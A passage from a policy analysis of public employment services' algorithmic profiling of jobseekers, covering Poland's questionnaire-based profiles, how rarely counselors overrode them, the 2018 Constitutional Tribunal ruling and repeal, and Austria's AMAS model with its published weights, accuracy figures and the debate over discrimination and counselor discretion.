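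Counselors dealt with the same gap in the form in different ways when a client was homeless. They ticked the nearest available answer, but they also tried to find out whether the client had another problem that was on the list, such as poor health or a lack of conviction about the need to work. Staff in one office also said they made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score was. The person then lost access to regular programmes because of a criterion that was not in the questionnaire.

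This last practice suggests that counselors who worked around the tool did not always do so to get their clients more help. According to Niklas, some adjusted the profile to the jobseeker's expectations. A person who wanted an internship needed profile II, but someone who wanted only health insurance was better off in profile III, which also saved the counselor a series of meetings. In that case, the jobseeker and the counselor would both have been content with a result that the designers wanted to prevent.

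The rules also made it possible to work around a profile by repeating the profiling, since a new interview might give a different result. This would presumably appear in the statistics as a new case, not an override. The examples in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's 2018 article are about questions and answers, not repeat profiling.

The override rate does not measure how common these practices were, because an adjusted answer looks the same in the records as any other. But the practices do mean that counselors disagreed with the tool more than 0.58 per cent of the time.

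### What the offices told the ministry

The lists of permitted help were not the only complaint in the ministry's survey of 21 March to 11 April 2016. Flaszyńska reports these results from the 327 offices that replied:

| Opinion | Share of offices |
|---|---|
| Profiling did not help them direct support better | 44.6% |
| Hard to say whether profiling was useful | 21.4% |
| The rules on profiling needed changing | 80.1% |
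| The lists of permitted help were unsuitable | 87.8% |
| The system was too inflexible | 54.1% |

AlgorithmWatch reports the first result as 44 per cent of job centres calling profiling useless in their day-to-day work. This is a stronger criticism than the one in Flaszyńska's account, where the offices were answering whether profiling made it easier to direct help to the right people. If the remaining third of offices said that it did, opinion on this point was divided. The offices agreed much more about the rules themselves.

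Although the offices were very dissatisfied with the system, they rarely changed a profile, partly because an override could not fix what most of them disliked. Almost nine in ten objected to the lists of help that the law attached to the profiles. A counselor could move a client from one list to another, but she could not combine the lists or add to them. For example, a jobseeker in profile III might be too ill to search for a job but still benefit from a short course. The counselor could keep him in profile III without the course, or move him to profile II, where the course came with obligations he could not meet. Even a counselor who thought profile III described him correctly might have objected to the help it allowed.

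Flaszyńska is less sympathetic to the offices. She argues that the lists were not as closed as offices claimed, because counselors could change a profile at any time as they learned more about a client. This is a fair point about clients in the wrong group, since a move to profile II opened every programme the office had. Her argument is weaker for counselors whose superiors did not want changes. She concedes this when she calls the fixed link between profiles and kinds of help a serious mistake, especially because individual counselors had limited independence in their decisions.

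The survey was also addressed to offices, while counselors were the ones who had to type the reason for an override. A director could tell the ministry that the system was too rigid without encouraging counselors to override it. In offices where counselors feared their supervisors, that would have produced this combination of complaints to the ministry and very few overrides.

After the government abolished profiling, Flaszyńska asked all 340 offices in January 2020 whether they could still identify clients who were far from the labour market. All 317 that replied said abolition had not affected this ability. Offices also said the old procedure had restricted what they could do for people in profile III, which made much of what they learned in the profiling interview useless. Most of the offices had wanted to change the tool, so they had an obvious interest in saying they could manage without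 it, but their answers agree with what they had told the ministry four years earlier.

### Were the profiles mostly acceptable?

The simplest defence of the low override rate is that few profiles needed changing, and there is some support for it. On Flaszyńska's figures, about 80 per cent of assigned profiles were already in the group with the widest range of help. For most people in that group, an override would have achieved nothing, even if the score was badly wrong about their chances. At least one office also found the sorting worth keeping after it was no longer compulsory. It replied in 2020 that it had replaced the old profiles with its own letters, using A for the first, B and C for the second and D for the third.

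The defence is weaker for the other 20 per cent, who were in profiles I and III. Even if every override in the ministry's figure had concerned one of them, counselors would have changed only about 3 per cent of their results. If counselors really agreed with the remaining 97 per cent, the questionnaire must have been very accurate about people at either end of the scale.

The algorithm is unlikely to have been accurate enough to explain why counselors so rarely overrode it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues concluded that it did not meet basic methodological standards and that the data about jobseekers were unreliable. The Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the offices it inspected, jobseekers had trouble understanding some questions and the suggested answers were ambiguous, which could lead to the wrong profile. Neither finding shows how many people the score put in the wrong group,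 and some counselors may have found most results reasonable. But because the ministry's own software discouraged overrides, their rarity was not proof of accuracy.

Another defence is that the pressure against overrides was justified. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska record that one official aim of profiling was to standardize assessments across the country. If every counselor had changed profiles as she saw fit, the old differences between counties could have returned. A manager who discouraged changes might therefore have been trying to treat clients equally, and requiring written reasons for exceptions was a reasonable way to do that.

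This argument is weak because the scores themselves varied with the interviewer. Making overrides difficult did not reduce that variation, and it gave counselors who disagreed with a profile a reason to choose a different answer instead. Managers could compare the written explanations for overrides, but when a counselor chose a different answer, the manager saw only an unchanged computed profile.

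## What the Polish Constitutional Tribunal struck down and what it upheld

The Human Rights Commissioner challenged profiling before the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal found that parliament had unconstitutionally left the rules of profiling to the labour minister. It also held that jobseekers did not need a separate right of appeal against their profile. Neither conclusion depended on how often counselors changed profiles.

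### The Commissioner's two complaints

The Commissioner (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich) is an ombudsman who can ask the Tribunal to review a law. Adam Bodnar, the Commissioner at the time, raised profiling in a letter after a newspaper reported in May 2016 that the ministry was considering new rules. He then applied to the Tribunal on 7 December.

His first objection was to Article 33(2b) of the employment act, which required county offices to set a profile but gave jobseekers no adequate way to appeal against it. Jobseekers had complained to him that a profile could shut them out of a programme even though their office was running it. He accepted that the general rules of administrative procedure might offer some remedy, but thought it too weak. Offices did not have to give reasons that a court could examine, and the act set no deadline for dealing with a complaint.

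The second complaint concerned Article 34a(3c), which required the minister to set out in a regulation how offices set profiles and what they did afterwards. The Commissioner called this a blank authorisation because Parliament had not specified which personal data the offices could collect, how long they could keep them, or how a jobseeker could have them corrected or deleted.

*The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, a short English summary from the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, describes the new forms of assistance as effective but objects to the use of personal data without proper guarantees.

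The minister defended both provisions. The Speaker of the Sejm (the lower house of parliament) and the Prosecutor General defended the lack of an appeal but agreed with the Commissioner that Article 34a(3c) was unconstitutional.

### The ruling

Five judges decided the case unanimously, in closed session, from the written submissions. Their judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), disposed of the challenged provisions as follows:

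| Provision | Articles of the constitution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 33(2b) of the employment act, in so far as it provided no separate appeal against a profile | 45(1) and 78 | Constitutional |
| Article 34a(3c) of the employment act, the minister's power to regulate profiling | 51(1) and 51(5) with 31(3), and 92(1) | Unconstitutional; lapses 12 months after publication |
| The parts of the regulation that listed the factors for a profile | None | Proceedings discontinued |

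The judges did not need to examine the regulation separately, because a regulation loses its force once its statutory basis falls.

### Why parliament had to write the rules

Under Article 51 of the constitution, only a statute can oblige people to disclose information about themselves, and a statute must also set the principles and procedure for collecting it. Article 31(3) likewise allows only statutes to limit constitutional rights. Ministers can issue regulations to carry out a statute, but Article 92(1) requires parliament to give them a detailed authorisation with guidelines on the content.

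The Tribunal held that profiling was a way of collecting information about people, so the employment act should have set out which data the offices used and how they used them. The act covered only who took part, when profiling took place and what help followed. Jobseekers could find the general factors in the regulation, but they learned the actual questions only when the counselor began asking them. The questionnaire was also more specific than the regulation. For example, the regulation mentioned reasons for taking up work, while the questionnaire included a question on whether the person would rather stay unemployed than work for the minimum wage.

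The minister replied that offices needed these data to help people and had collected most of them for years. The judges traced the registration rules back to 1989 and found the claim about past collection only partly true. The data on a person's distance from the labour market had changed little, but most of the factors for readiness to work were new. A long-standing practice could still be unconstitutional, and administrative efficiency is not a ground for limiting rights under Article 31(3). Austrian courts later took a more lenient view of the legal basis for AMAS.

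Article 34a(3c) also failed because its only guideline was that the minister should bear in mind "increasing the unemployed person's chances on the labour market". The judges considered this a paraphrase of the act's overall purpose, which would have fitted almost any regulation. The guideline did not show whether the minister was meant to ask about sex, age and disability, or whether he could add appearance, race or religion, which also matter to many employers.

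Members of parliament may not have known what they were authorising. The original bill would have let the minister set even the lists of help available for each profile. After the data protection authority and the Sejm's experts objected, a subcommittee moved the lists into the act. But the draft regulation attached to the bill was out of date before the second reading, and the judges found no evidence that members had seen the newer version.

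This reasoning did not rule out profiling or the scoring of personal characteristics. Parliament could have put the same questions into a statute, although somebody might then have challenged them on other grounds, such as discrimination.

### Why the constitution did not require a separate appeal

The minister, the Speaker and the Prosecutor General all described profiling as a technical operation that decided nothing. The Tribunal agreed only about the first stage, in which the office gathered facts. The Tribunal found that turning those facts into points and assigning a profile involved an assessment that mattered a great deal to the jobseeker. It therefore classed profiling as its own kind of administrative act, which went further than registration but was not an administrative decision.

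They then gave several reasons why the constitution did not require a separate appeal. One was that it gives nobody a right to a particular kind of help from an employment office. It obliges the state to run programmes against unemployment, but an individual cannot demand a place on one, so parliament had more freedom to limit the means of appeal.

The judges also held that a profile did not finally settle anyone's rights. It ruled out some kinds of help without guaranteeing the others, since the office still had to decide whether to grant them. Profiling was therefore neither a "case" that Article 45(1) entitles a person to bring before a court, nor a "decision" open to appeal under Article 78. Even if it were a decision, it would be a preliminary one, which a court could review together with the final decision. Parliament was entitled to prefer this arrangement because an appeal at every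 stage would have slowed the offices down and made them more expensive to run.

The argument is reasonable for a jobseeker in profile II, who could apply for a business grant and contest a refusal. It is less convincing for profile III, which excluded all the regular programmes from the start. If a counselor told the seamstress in the earlier example that her profile did not allow internships, she might never apply for one, and so would have no refusal to contest. The judges called the existing means of review flawed but did not think the constitution required anything better.

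### How a jobseeker could still complain

A jobseeker who disagreed with a profile could ask the office for a new one. The minister told the Tribunal that this was possible at any time, and the ministry had said much the same to members of parliament. But the regulation did not expressly give jobseekers this right, and some offices had questioned whether such requests were admissible.

The other way was to wait until the office issued a formal decision, such as refusing a grant or removing the person from the register. The jobseeker could appeal it to the voivode, the government's representative in the province, and then go to an administrative court. The voivode could examine documents and hear witnesses about the profiling interview. The court could review whether the decision was lawful but had only limited power to take evidence.

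The Tribunal found only two published judgments that dealt with profiling even indirectly, both from the administrative court in Poznań. In the 2015 case, a man had lost his unemployed status for refusing to draw up an individual action plan. He claimed that the counselor had fitted his replies to the on-screen options as she liked and then forced him to accept the form. He said the answers were hers, not his, and that he would gladly accept help once the office had profiled him properly. The court read a printout of the questionnaire, considered a recording of the interview, and ruled against him, finding that he had persistently refused to answer.

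That recording weakens one of the minister's arguments against an appeal, which was that the reviewing body would have to judge an unrecorded conversation. Recordings may have been unusual, but this one shows that an office could make the interview reviewable.

In the 2016 case, by contrast, the court overturned an office's refusal to give a woman a stipend to continue her education. The office had refused because it had placed her in profile III four months earlier. The court held that profiling must not be automated or rest only on a single questionnaire, that offices could not apply the computer system mechanically, and that they had to keep profiles up to date. It told the office to profile her again, with a full assessment of her needs and abilities, and then to reconsider the stipend.

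AlgorithmWatch writes that jobseekers could neither challenge the computer's decision nor demand human intervention. They had no direct right to do either, but the woman in Poznań obtained both by challenging a later decision. Still, two published judgments in four years are weak evidence of an effective remedy when more than a million people were on the register. The Commissioner had also objected that court proceedings took too long for an unemployed person. The Tribunal replied that it had no power to review how quickly courts worked in practice, and that jobseekers could file a complaint about excessive delay.

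Refusing to be profiled was not a practical alternative, because anyone who refused lost unemployed status. They could still register as a "person seeking work", a category without profiles, but it came without unemployment benefit or health insurance and offered less help.

### What the judges wrote about counselors

The judges discuss the counselor's role and note that the score did not bind her. They did not condemn automated decisions or counselors who approved them without thinking.

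The judges found no complete or current data on how often counselors departed from the score. The best evidence they could cite was a 2015 Panoptykon Foundation study of 35 offices. In some offices, counselors changed profiles fairly often on their own initiative. In others, they almost never did, or did so only when the jobseeker asked in writing. Even offices with similar numbers of unemployed people differed considerably. The very low national override rate therefore did not reflect differences in local practice, but the judges drew no legal conclusion from those differences. They did not consider whether counselors had the time or independence to disagree with a score.

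In their legal reasoning, the judges mentioned overrides only as an example of what was missing from the act. They listed the possibility of setting a profile by hand among the matters that parliament should have regulated, alongside the collection of data and the calculation of points. The rule existed only in the ministry's questionnaire and handbook, which offices had to use but which were not law. The judges objected because the rule was not in the act, and their objection would have applied equally if counselors had overridden half of all profiles.

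The data protection authority had gone further in its written opinion of January 2018, warning that the law did not rule out assigning a profile solely by automated processing, and that jobseekers lacked the safeguards that Polish law and Article 22 of the GDPR required for such processing.

The Tribunal addressed this point on the same day as the judgment in a separate decision, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018). The decision alerted parliament and the minister to gaps in the law that the judgment could not cover for procedural reasons. The judges wrote that a statute must settle whether the computer's result was binding or a counselor could correct it. If the result was binding, the GDPR would require further safeguards, in most cases including the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

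In the same decision, the Tribunal criticised the lack of explicit consent to the use of personal data, and the lack of rules on how long offices kept the data and how jobseekers could request a new profile. The judges objected in particular to removing people from the register for refusing a procedure they were told so little about.

Even on overrides, the judges were concerned with what the law allowed counselors to do. Parliament could have resolved that point by adding one sentence to let counselors change a profile, but this would not have made a counselor with a four-minute interview any better able to use that power. The court in Poznań came closest among the Polish courts to addressing the problem of nominal discretion when it told an office not to apply the computer system mechanically.

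### Abolition in 2019

The Journal of Laws published the judgment on 14 June 2018, which gave parliament until June 2019 to act. In the meantime offices could continue profiling, and decisions they had already made remained valid. The judges allowed this delay so that jobseekers would not lose support and parliament could prepare new profiling rules.

The government chose to abolish profiling instead. Its explanatory memorandum to the bill, in the records of the Sejm, gives the Tribunal's judgment as the reason a change was necessary. The memorandum also describes the questionnaire as an auxiliary tool and states that the counselor made the final decision on the profile.

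The law had to change by the deadline because of the judgment, but that doesn't explain why the government preferred repeal to a better statute. The judgment probably set a deadline for a change that the ministry was already considering. In its decision on gaps in the law, the Tribunal cites a January 2017 newspaper article announcing the end of compulsory profiling. In 2016, most offices had told the ministry that they wanted different rules, although nearly 35 per cent considered profiling useful.

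According to *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* (Kuba and Staszewska, 2022), an act of 26 April 2019 repealed profiling. Profiling ended that June, although AlgorithmWatch had reported that the government planned to end it in December. Offices then based their help only on the individual action plan, which had to take account of a person's education, experience and ability to take up work or start a business.

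Since parliament repealed profiling for formal reasons, Kuba and Staszewska think it could return, perhaps in a more advanced form based on artificial intelligence. They regard profiling with human involvement as less risky than decisions by a computer alone. That is true if the person can really change the result, which is doubtful for many Polish offices. They also mention that legal scholars had earlier criticized offices for having too much discretion over whether to change a profile. A clear rule on requests from jobseekers would have addressed this criticism without making the score binding.

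In an article whose English title begins *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, Flaszyńska asks whether profiling was "an unsuccessful experiment or a missed opportunity". According to the abstract, profiling became a routine procedure over time, and the help for people furthest from the labour market was only symbolic. The abstract also names the Tribunal, the Commissioner and office staff as critics of the limited lists of help. Staff did criticise the lists, but the Tribunal did not rule on whether they were suitable.

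There is a good case that repealing the system was a missed opportunity. The government had a year in which it could have widened the lists of help, and offered more to the people furthest from the labour market, while keeping the interview. Parliament also avoided having to define the counselor's power to change a profile, which a new statute would have required.

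## How Austria's model computed a jobseeker's chances

AMAS used records the AMS already held and had no questionnaire. Synthesis Forschung, a research company in Vienna, developed the model for about €237,000. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) explains the method and gives the weights for one of the model's 96 variants.

### What went into the model

The model used a jobseeker's sex, age group, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation group, work and unemployment over the past four years, and regional labour market. Most of the data came from employers' reports to the social insurance system or from what jobseekers told the AMS. A counselor's correction to an entry affected the IC value at the next calculation date, according to AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a reply to Austria's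 Ombud for Equal Treatment.

Most of the categories were broad. There were three age groups and two occupation groups, production and services. Health impairment was a single yes or no. The regional input depended on the jobseeker's home district, not on where the person was looking for work. Districts were sorted into five types by comparing how many people there became unemployed with how many started a job.

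The model covered past employment in more detail, and the AMS found that this influenced the result most. It counted days in unsubsidised work and the years in which the person had opened a "case", the AMS's term for a spell of registration. It also recorded whether any case had lasted 180 days or more, and the most intensive programme the person had attended.

Many people did not have four years of complete Austrian records, so Synthesis built separate variants for young people, migrants and people with gaps in their employment history. The variant also depended on how long the current case had lasted, with separate versions for the start of a case, every third month up to the 24th, and months 30, 36 and 48. With two predictions, four populations and twelve points in time, the model had 96 variants.

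### Two predictions and three groups

The short-term prediction was the probability of at least 90 days of unsubsidised employment within seven months. The long-term prediction was the probability of at least 180 days within 24 months. Part-time work counted if it carried full social insurance.

Synthesis calculated the weights using logistic regression on cases from 2015 and 2016, drawn from about 1.2 million a year. This method chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A case from 2016 needed employment data from 2017 before it could be used to calculate scores in 2018. The AMS planned to update the data every year.

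Everyone with the same combination of characteristics received the same IC value. There were 81,000 possible combinations, of which about 29,000 occurred in practice.

| Customer group | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | More than 66% probability of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work in the next 7 months |
| Low | Less than 25% probability of at least 180 days' unsubsidised work in the next 24 months |
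| Medium | Everyone else |

The high and low groups therefore depended on different predictions, whereas the Polish profiles were ranges on a single scale. A few fixed rules took priority over the calculation. Besides the protection for under-25s, the AMS put everyone under 18 in the medium group and anyone with a firm job offer in the high group.

### The published equation

Holl and colleagues give the weights for the short-term prediction at the start of a case, for people with complete records. The calculation has two steps:

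s = 0.10 + the weights that apply to the jobseeker

IC value = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second step turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. These are the weights:

| Input | Weight 0 | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Man | Woman −0.14 |
| Age | Under 30 | 30 to 49 −0.13; 50 or over −0.70 |
| Citizenship | Austria | Other EU +0.16; outside the EU −0.05 |
| Education | Compulsory school at most | Apprenticeship or vocational school +0.28; higher secondary school or university +0.01 |
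| Health impairment | No | Yes −0.67 |
| Care duties (women only) | No | Yes −0.15 |
| Occupation | Services | Production +0.17 |
| Region | Type 1 | Type 2 −0.34; type 3 −0.18; type 4 −0.83; type 5 −0.82 |
| Work in the past four years | 1,028 days or more | Fewer −0.74 |
| Years with a case, out of the past four | None | One +0.65; two +1.19; three or four +1.98 |
| Any case of 180 days or more | No | Yes −0.80 |
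| Most intensive programme attended | None | Support −0.57; training −0.21; subsidised job −0.43 |

A young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling and zeros in all the other rows has a sum of 0.10 and an IC value of 52 per cent. A completed apprenticeship would raise his sum to 0.38 and his IC value to 59 per cent. Near the middle of the scale, a weight of 0.1 changes the probability by about 2.5 percentage points.

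Surprisingly, having registered as unemployed in three or four of the past four years adds 1.98, the largest weight in the table. The reason is probably seasonal work, since a hotel worker who registers every autumn is usually back at work within months. The equation predicts a quick return to work, whether or not the job lasts.

Attending a programme lowers the score. Counselors presumably sent people who already had difficulty finding work to these courses, so the lower score does not mean that the courses did harm. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes programme attendance as one of the few inputs jobseekers could influence. But under these weights, a jobseeker who took a course would have had a lower IC value the next time she became unemployed, unless the course had also changed another input.

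### Two jobseekers who differ only in sex

Two hypothetical jobseekers, a man and a woman, have just lost their jobs in shops. Both are 42, Austrian and in good health, have completed an apprenticeship, and live in a type 3 region. Each has worked for more than 1,028 of the days counted and had one short case in the past four years. Neither has attended a programme, and the woman has no care duties.

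| Item | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0 | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Type 3 region | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| One year with a case | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| **Sum** | **0.72** | **0.58** |
| **IC value** | **67%** | **64%** |
| **Customer group** | **High** | **Medium** |

For the man, e^(−0.72) is 0.487, and 1 divided by 1.487 is 0.67. For the woman, e^(−0.58) is 0.560, and 1 divided by 1.560 is 0.64. She is in the medium group if her long-term probability is at least 25 per cent, which is very likely with a short-term probability as high as 0.64.

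A difference of three percentage points puts the man and the woman in different groups, and the woman's group has better access to programmes. Age could matter much more. If the man were 50 instead of 42, his IC value would be 54 per cent.

The result also depends on the version of the equation. In the summer of 2019 the digital rights organisation epicenter.works asked the AMS for details and received a version with 371 terms. Many of these terms apply only to combinations of characteristics, such as being a woman and over 50. With these weights, the man's IC value is about 64 per cent and the woman's about 58. Both are in the medium group, and the gap between them is wider.

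Neither version shows how a jobseeker ended up in the low group, because that depended on the long-term prediction. The AMS told epicenter.works that documenting the other variants in the same way would cost about €4,500. Without the weights for those variants, an outsider could not recalculate who belonged in the low group, the classification that restricted a jobseeker's options most.

### How accurate the forecasts were

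The AMS claimed an accuracy of at least 80 per cent for the high group and 85 per cent for the low group. That means at least 80 of every 100 people rated high at the start of their unemployment worked for 90 days within seven months. Up to 15 of every 100 people rated low found enough work despite the forecast.

Holl and colleagues report 440,000 cases with complete records at the start of unemployment, of which 32 per cent were in the high range and 4 per cent in the low range. Based on the percentages above, about 28,000 of these cases were wrongly rated high and about 2,600 wrongly rated low.

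Low ratings became much more common as a case went on. Among cases with complete records, 45 per cent were in the low range after 12 months and 65 per cent after 24 months. Low ratings were also common among some people with incomplete records. In Vienna, 29 per cent of those with gaps in their employment history were in the low range from the start.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of the model's quality than they seem. If the probabilities are right, a group of people who each have more than a 66 per cent chance must succeed more than 66 per cent of the time. Stricter thresholds raise accuracy in the outer groups but leave more people in the middle. The AMS acknowledged that it had chosen thresholds of 66 and 25 per cent to reach the accuracy it reported.

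*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* criticises the AMS for publishing only this measure, called precision, which is the share of correct forecasts within one group. Precision does not count people who belonged in an outer group but ended up in the medium one. The AMS replied that being in the medium group implied no forecast and so could not be an error. It had deliberately let doubtful cases fall there, which was sensible because the medium group was to have the best access to programmes. But this means the 80 and 85 per cent figures do not describe the model's accuracy for all jobseekers.

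### What the model left out

In its reply to epicenter.works, the AMS (2019) confirmed that the software did not consider motivation. The AMS expected counselors to consider it in the interview, along with informal skills and personal and professional contacts. The Ombud for Equal Treatment had suggested adding a person's actual occupation and special skills. The AMS answered that it used the available data relevant to the forecast.

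The model had no input for debt or housing either. Addiction could count at most as a health impairment, with the same weight as a bad back. A jobseeker who was about to lose her flat and unable to start a job could therefore have the same IC value as one with a secure home.

Some of these omissions, such as motivation, are easy to defend, because official records contain little reliable information on it and the Polish questionnaire had shown how badly a short interview could measure it. But counselors who knew about a jobseeker's debts or contacts had information that the model lacked, and this was the main reason for letting them change the result.

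### What each group was to receive

The AMS had not settled all the details by April 2019, but its reply to the Ombud describes the plan:

| Customer group | Support | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| High | Service zone of the local office, with little individual attention | No longer courses |
| Medium | Advice zone, with more attention | Regular programmes |
| Low | Advice zone or an outside support organisation, as the jobseeker preferred | The most expensive programmes only if the counselor or the outside organisation expected them to succeed |

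The outside organisations were to give people at least twice as much attention as the advice zones did. The AMS also wanted to pay employers higher wage subsidies for hiring people with lower long-term chances. The low group would therefore have received more personal support but less expensive training.

Money was an important reason for the plan. In *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, a set of AMS training slides, Marte-Huainigg (2020) introduced the system by citing a rise in unemployment from 6.7 per cent in 2011 to 9.1 per cent in 2015. By 2019, unemployment was falling and the labour ministry was describing AMAS as a way to save money and staff.

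The AMS expected programmes to be most effective for the medium group. It argued that long courses kept people with high chances out of work longer than necessary. For people on the edge of the labour market, intensive support often helped more than training or job-creation projects.

These claims may be right, but the AMS could not confirm them from the IC value, which estimates how likely a person is to work, not how much a programme would change that likelihood. A course might raise one jobseeker's chances from 20 to 40 per cent and another's from 50 to 52, in which case the money would do more good in the low group. To measure a course's effect, the AMS would have had to compare similar people who did and did not take it. The past outcomes used to calculate the IC values also included the effects of help that people had already received.

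The Austrian Ombudsman Board, quoted in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, argued that if the forecasts of poor chances kept coming true, the AMS's support had evidently not improved those jobseekers' prospects.

### The dispute over discrimination

The negative weights for women, older people and people with health impairments caused a public controversy when Synthesis published them. Critics objected that a public authority was subtracting points for being a woman and counting care duties only against women. The AMS replied that in its data, care duties reduced women's employment but not men's.

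The AMS's main defence was that the model described the labour market as it was. It admitted to epicenter.works that employers' prejudices therefore reappeared in the model, but argued that leaving them out would distort the results. Its example was a 52-year-old man who had lost his job after a health breakdown and could no longer work in his academic profession. It said he would not feel taken seriously if it ignored his age and illness and told him his chances were high.

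This is a good argument for including age and health in a forecast, but it does not show that the AMS should use the forecast to decide who gets training. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* warns of a feedback loop, in which groups with low scores get less help, do worse as a result, and receive even lower scores when the AMS updates the data. It also objects that the published equation simply adds up disadvantages, although being a migrant woman can involve problems that neither migrant men nor other women have. The 371-term version partly answers this objection, since being a woman adds 0.15 for a young Austrian with only compulsory schooling in a service job, while other terms lower the score for women who are older, have an impairment or work in production.

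The AMS also argued that a low score need not mean less help. Its principle was that people with lower chances should get more intensive support, and it kept separate budgets for older, disabled and long-term unemployed people. It conceded that low chances might exclude a person from some funded programmes, which could lead to indirect unequal treatment. It promised that women's share of funding would stay above their share of the unemployed, though not necessarily at its former target of 50 per cent, because the minister had changed the instructions.

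A negative weight could help or harm a jobseeker, depending on which threshold they were near. It helped the woman in the example by moving her from the high group to the medium one. Among cases with complete records, 39 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women were in the high range at the start, while 3 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women were in the low range. The AMS nevertheless told the Ombud that women were under-represented in the low group overall, because being a woman raised the score in long cases. The figures and the AMS's claim can both be true, since the figures cover only the start of a case.

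Older people had more reason to worry. The AMS confirmed that they and refugees were over-represented in the low group. People with health impairments had almost as large a deduction as the over-50s, so many of them were probably in the low group too. For these jobseekers, a negative weight was much more likely to mean losing a training course than gaining one.

The model grouped citizenship into Austria, other EU countries and the rest of the world. The AMS argued that these categories revealed nothing about ethnic origin, even indirectly. This is hard to accept, because citizenship and ethnic origin are clearly related, even though one does not determine the other.

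### A test on young jobseekers

In 2025 researchers tested the variant for young adults on 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. They had survey answers and employment records for each person, and used about 200 of them for the evaluation. The test covered only the short-term prediction because the AMS did not put under-25s in the low group.

The model was right for 67 per cent of the people in the test group. Only half of those it rated high found enough work within seven months, compared with 73 per cent in the AMS's own figures for this variant. It gave a high rating to only 15 per cent of the people who found enough work. These results imply that about a third of the test group found enough work, so rating nobody high would have been right about as often. They also imply that the model rated only about 20 people high, which makes the figure of one half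 very uncertain.

The model rated young women's chances as high more often than young men's, contrary to what the public debate would suggest. The gap in the test group was 19 percentage points, although young women found work more often by only 9 points. Among people who did not find work, the model also wrongly rated women's chances as high more often than men's, and those women would have had less access to programmes.

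The researchers had to approximate health impairments and care duties from survey answers, and young people in Vienna are not typical of all Austrian jobseekers. The test also cannot show how often the model wrongly gave older or disabled people a low rating. When the researchers adjusted the classifications separately for women and men, the gap between them in high ratings fell from 19 points to 2, but the forecasts were less accurate than in any other version they tested.

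## What the Austrian counselor's final say consisted of

The AMS stored two classifications for each jobseeker, one from the computer and one from the counselor, and promised that the counselor's would count. Its internal documents describe in some detail how counselors were supposed to use this power. There is much less evidence of how they actually used it, because the project ended before AMAS became compulsory.

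### Two values for each jobseeker

Staff called the computed customer group the CAM and the group set by the counselor the BAM. In her training slides, Marte-Huainigg explains that counselors could change a classification in the BAM field. This added a second value to the record and did not change the calculation.

In *Arbeitsmarktchancen* (December 2019), the AMS gave counselors a script for explaining this to jobseekers. In it, the counselor says that her own assessment always counts for more than the computer's. She can add a classification if she doubts the computed one or sees the person's situation differently. The AMS had already told the Ombud for Equal Treatment in April 2019 that counselors should form their own view. A public leaflet from the labour ministry (BMASGK), *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), also says that the counselor always decides on the jobseeker's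 actual group.

Marte-Huainigg lists two cases in which counselors did not have the final say. They could not change a jobseeker's group if one of the AMS's fixed rules had determined it, such as the rule that put everyone with a firm job offer in the high group. They also had to defer to the "perspective check", an assessment by an outside organisation, if its result differed from theirs.

The fixed rules were mostly harmless, but they could cause problems when a record was out of date. If a 35-year-old's job offer fell through on the fifth of the month, her counselor could delete it from the record straight away, but the change would not affect her classification until the next monthly calculation. Until then the rule would keep her in the high group, and, as the slides are worded, her counselor could not move her out of it.

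### An interview, step by step

The slides include the record of a 42-year-old electrical engineer in Salzburg who had been out of work for nine to twelve months. The computer estimated his chance of meeting the short-term employment target at 25 per cent and the long-term one at 36 per cent, which put him in the medium group. Under the AMS's guidance, his interview would have gone roughly as follows.

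The counselor opened the jobseeker's record and saw both percentages, the computed group and a short text naming features that stood out in his case. For a new jobseeker, these normally appeared the day after registration, so the counselor could have seen them before speaking to the person at any length.

She then had to discuss his chances with him. The script advised her to avoid abbreviations and to talk mainly about his opportunities, not the group or the percentages. If he asked why she rated him that way, she was to answer that the rating came from a probability calculation and was not her personal assessment. She could name the two features that had influenced it most and give him a printout. The script also had her ask how he saw his own chances, because the data did not cover everything that mattered.

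The counselor's answer about the probability calculation was honest, since she had not yet made her own assessment. She had told the jobseeker that the result was not hers and that her opinion counted for more. But if she then left his group unchanged, he could easily have concluded that the computer had decided.

Suppose the engineer mentions that a former employer will probably take him back in the spring. This is not a firm offer, so no fixed rule applies, and the counselor has to judge how likely he is to be rehired. If she considers his chances high, she enters "high" in the BAM field. He might not want that rating, because the AMS planned to exclude people with high chances from longer courses.

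If the counselor thought a jobseeker's chances were low, his prospects would be re-examined in a perspective check, using standard tests and interviews, before he could be moved into the low group. The AMS described no such check for moving someone out of the low group, so that would have been easier.

Marte-Huainigg writes that the counselor could also enter a reason for changing the computed group, which leaves open whether the software required one. In Poland a reason was compulsory. The AMS planned for counselors to explain their reasons to jobseekers in the interview, and to include those reasons in its reply to anyone who requested their personal data. This might have made counselors more careful about moving people to a lower group, since jobseekers could read what their counselors had written about them.

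If the engineer and the counselor agreed that the computer was wrong, the script allowed her to record what they had agreed. If they disagreed, she had to explain her view and try to reach a common assessment. According to PPC Land, a trade news site that reported on the court judgment of September 2025, counselors also had to document such disagreements. The decision was still hers, within the AMS's guidelines, because jobseekers had no legal right to a particular programme. He could complain to the office's managers or to an ombudsperson.

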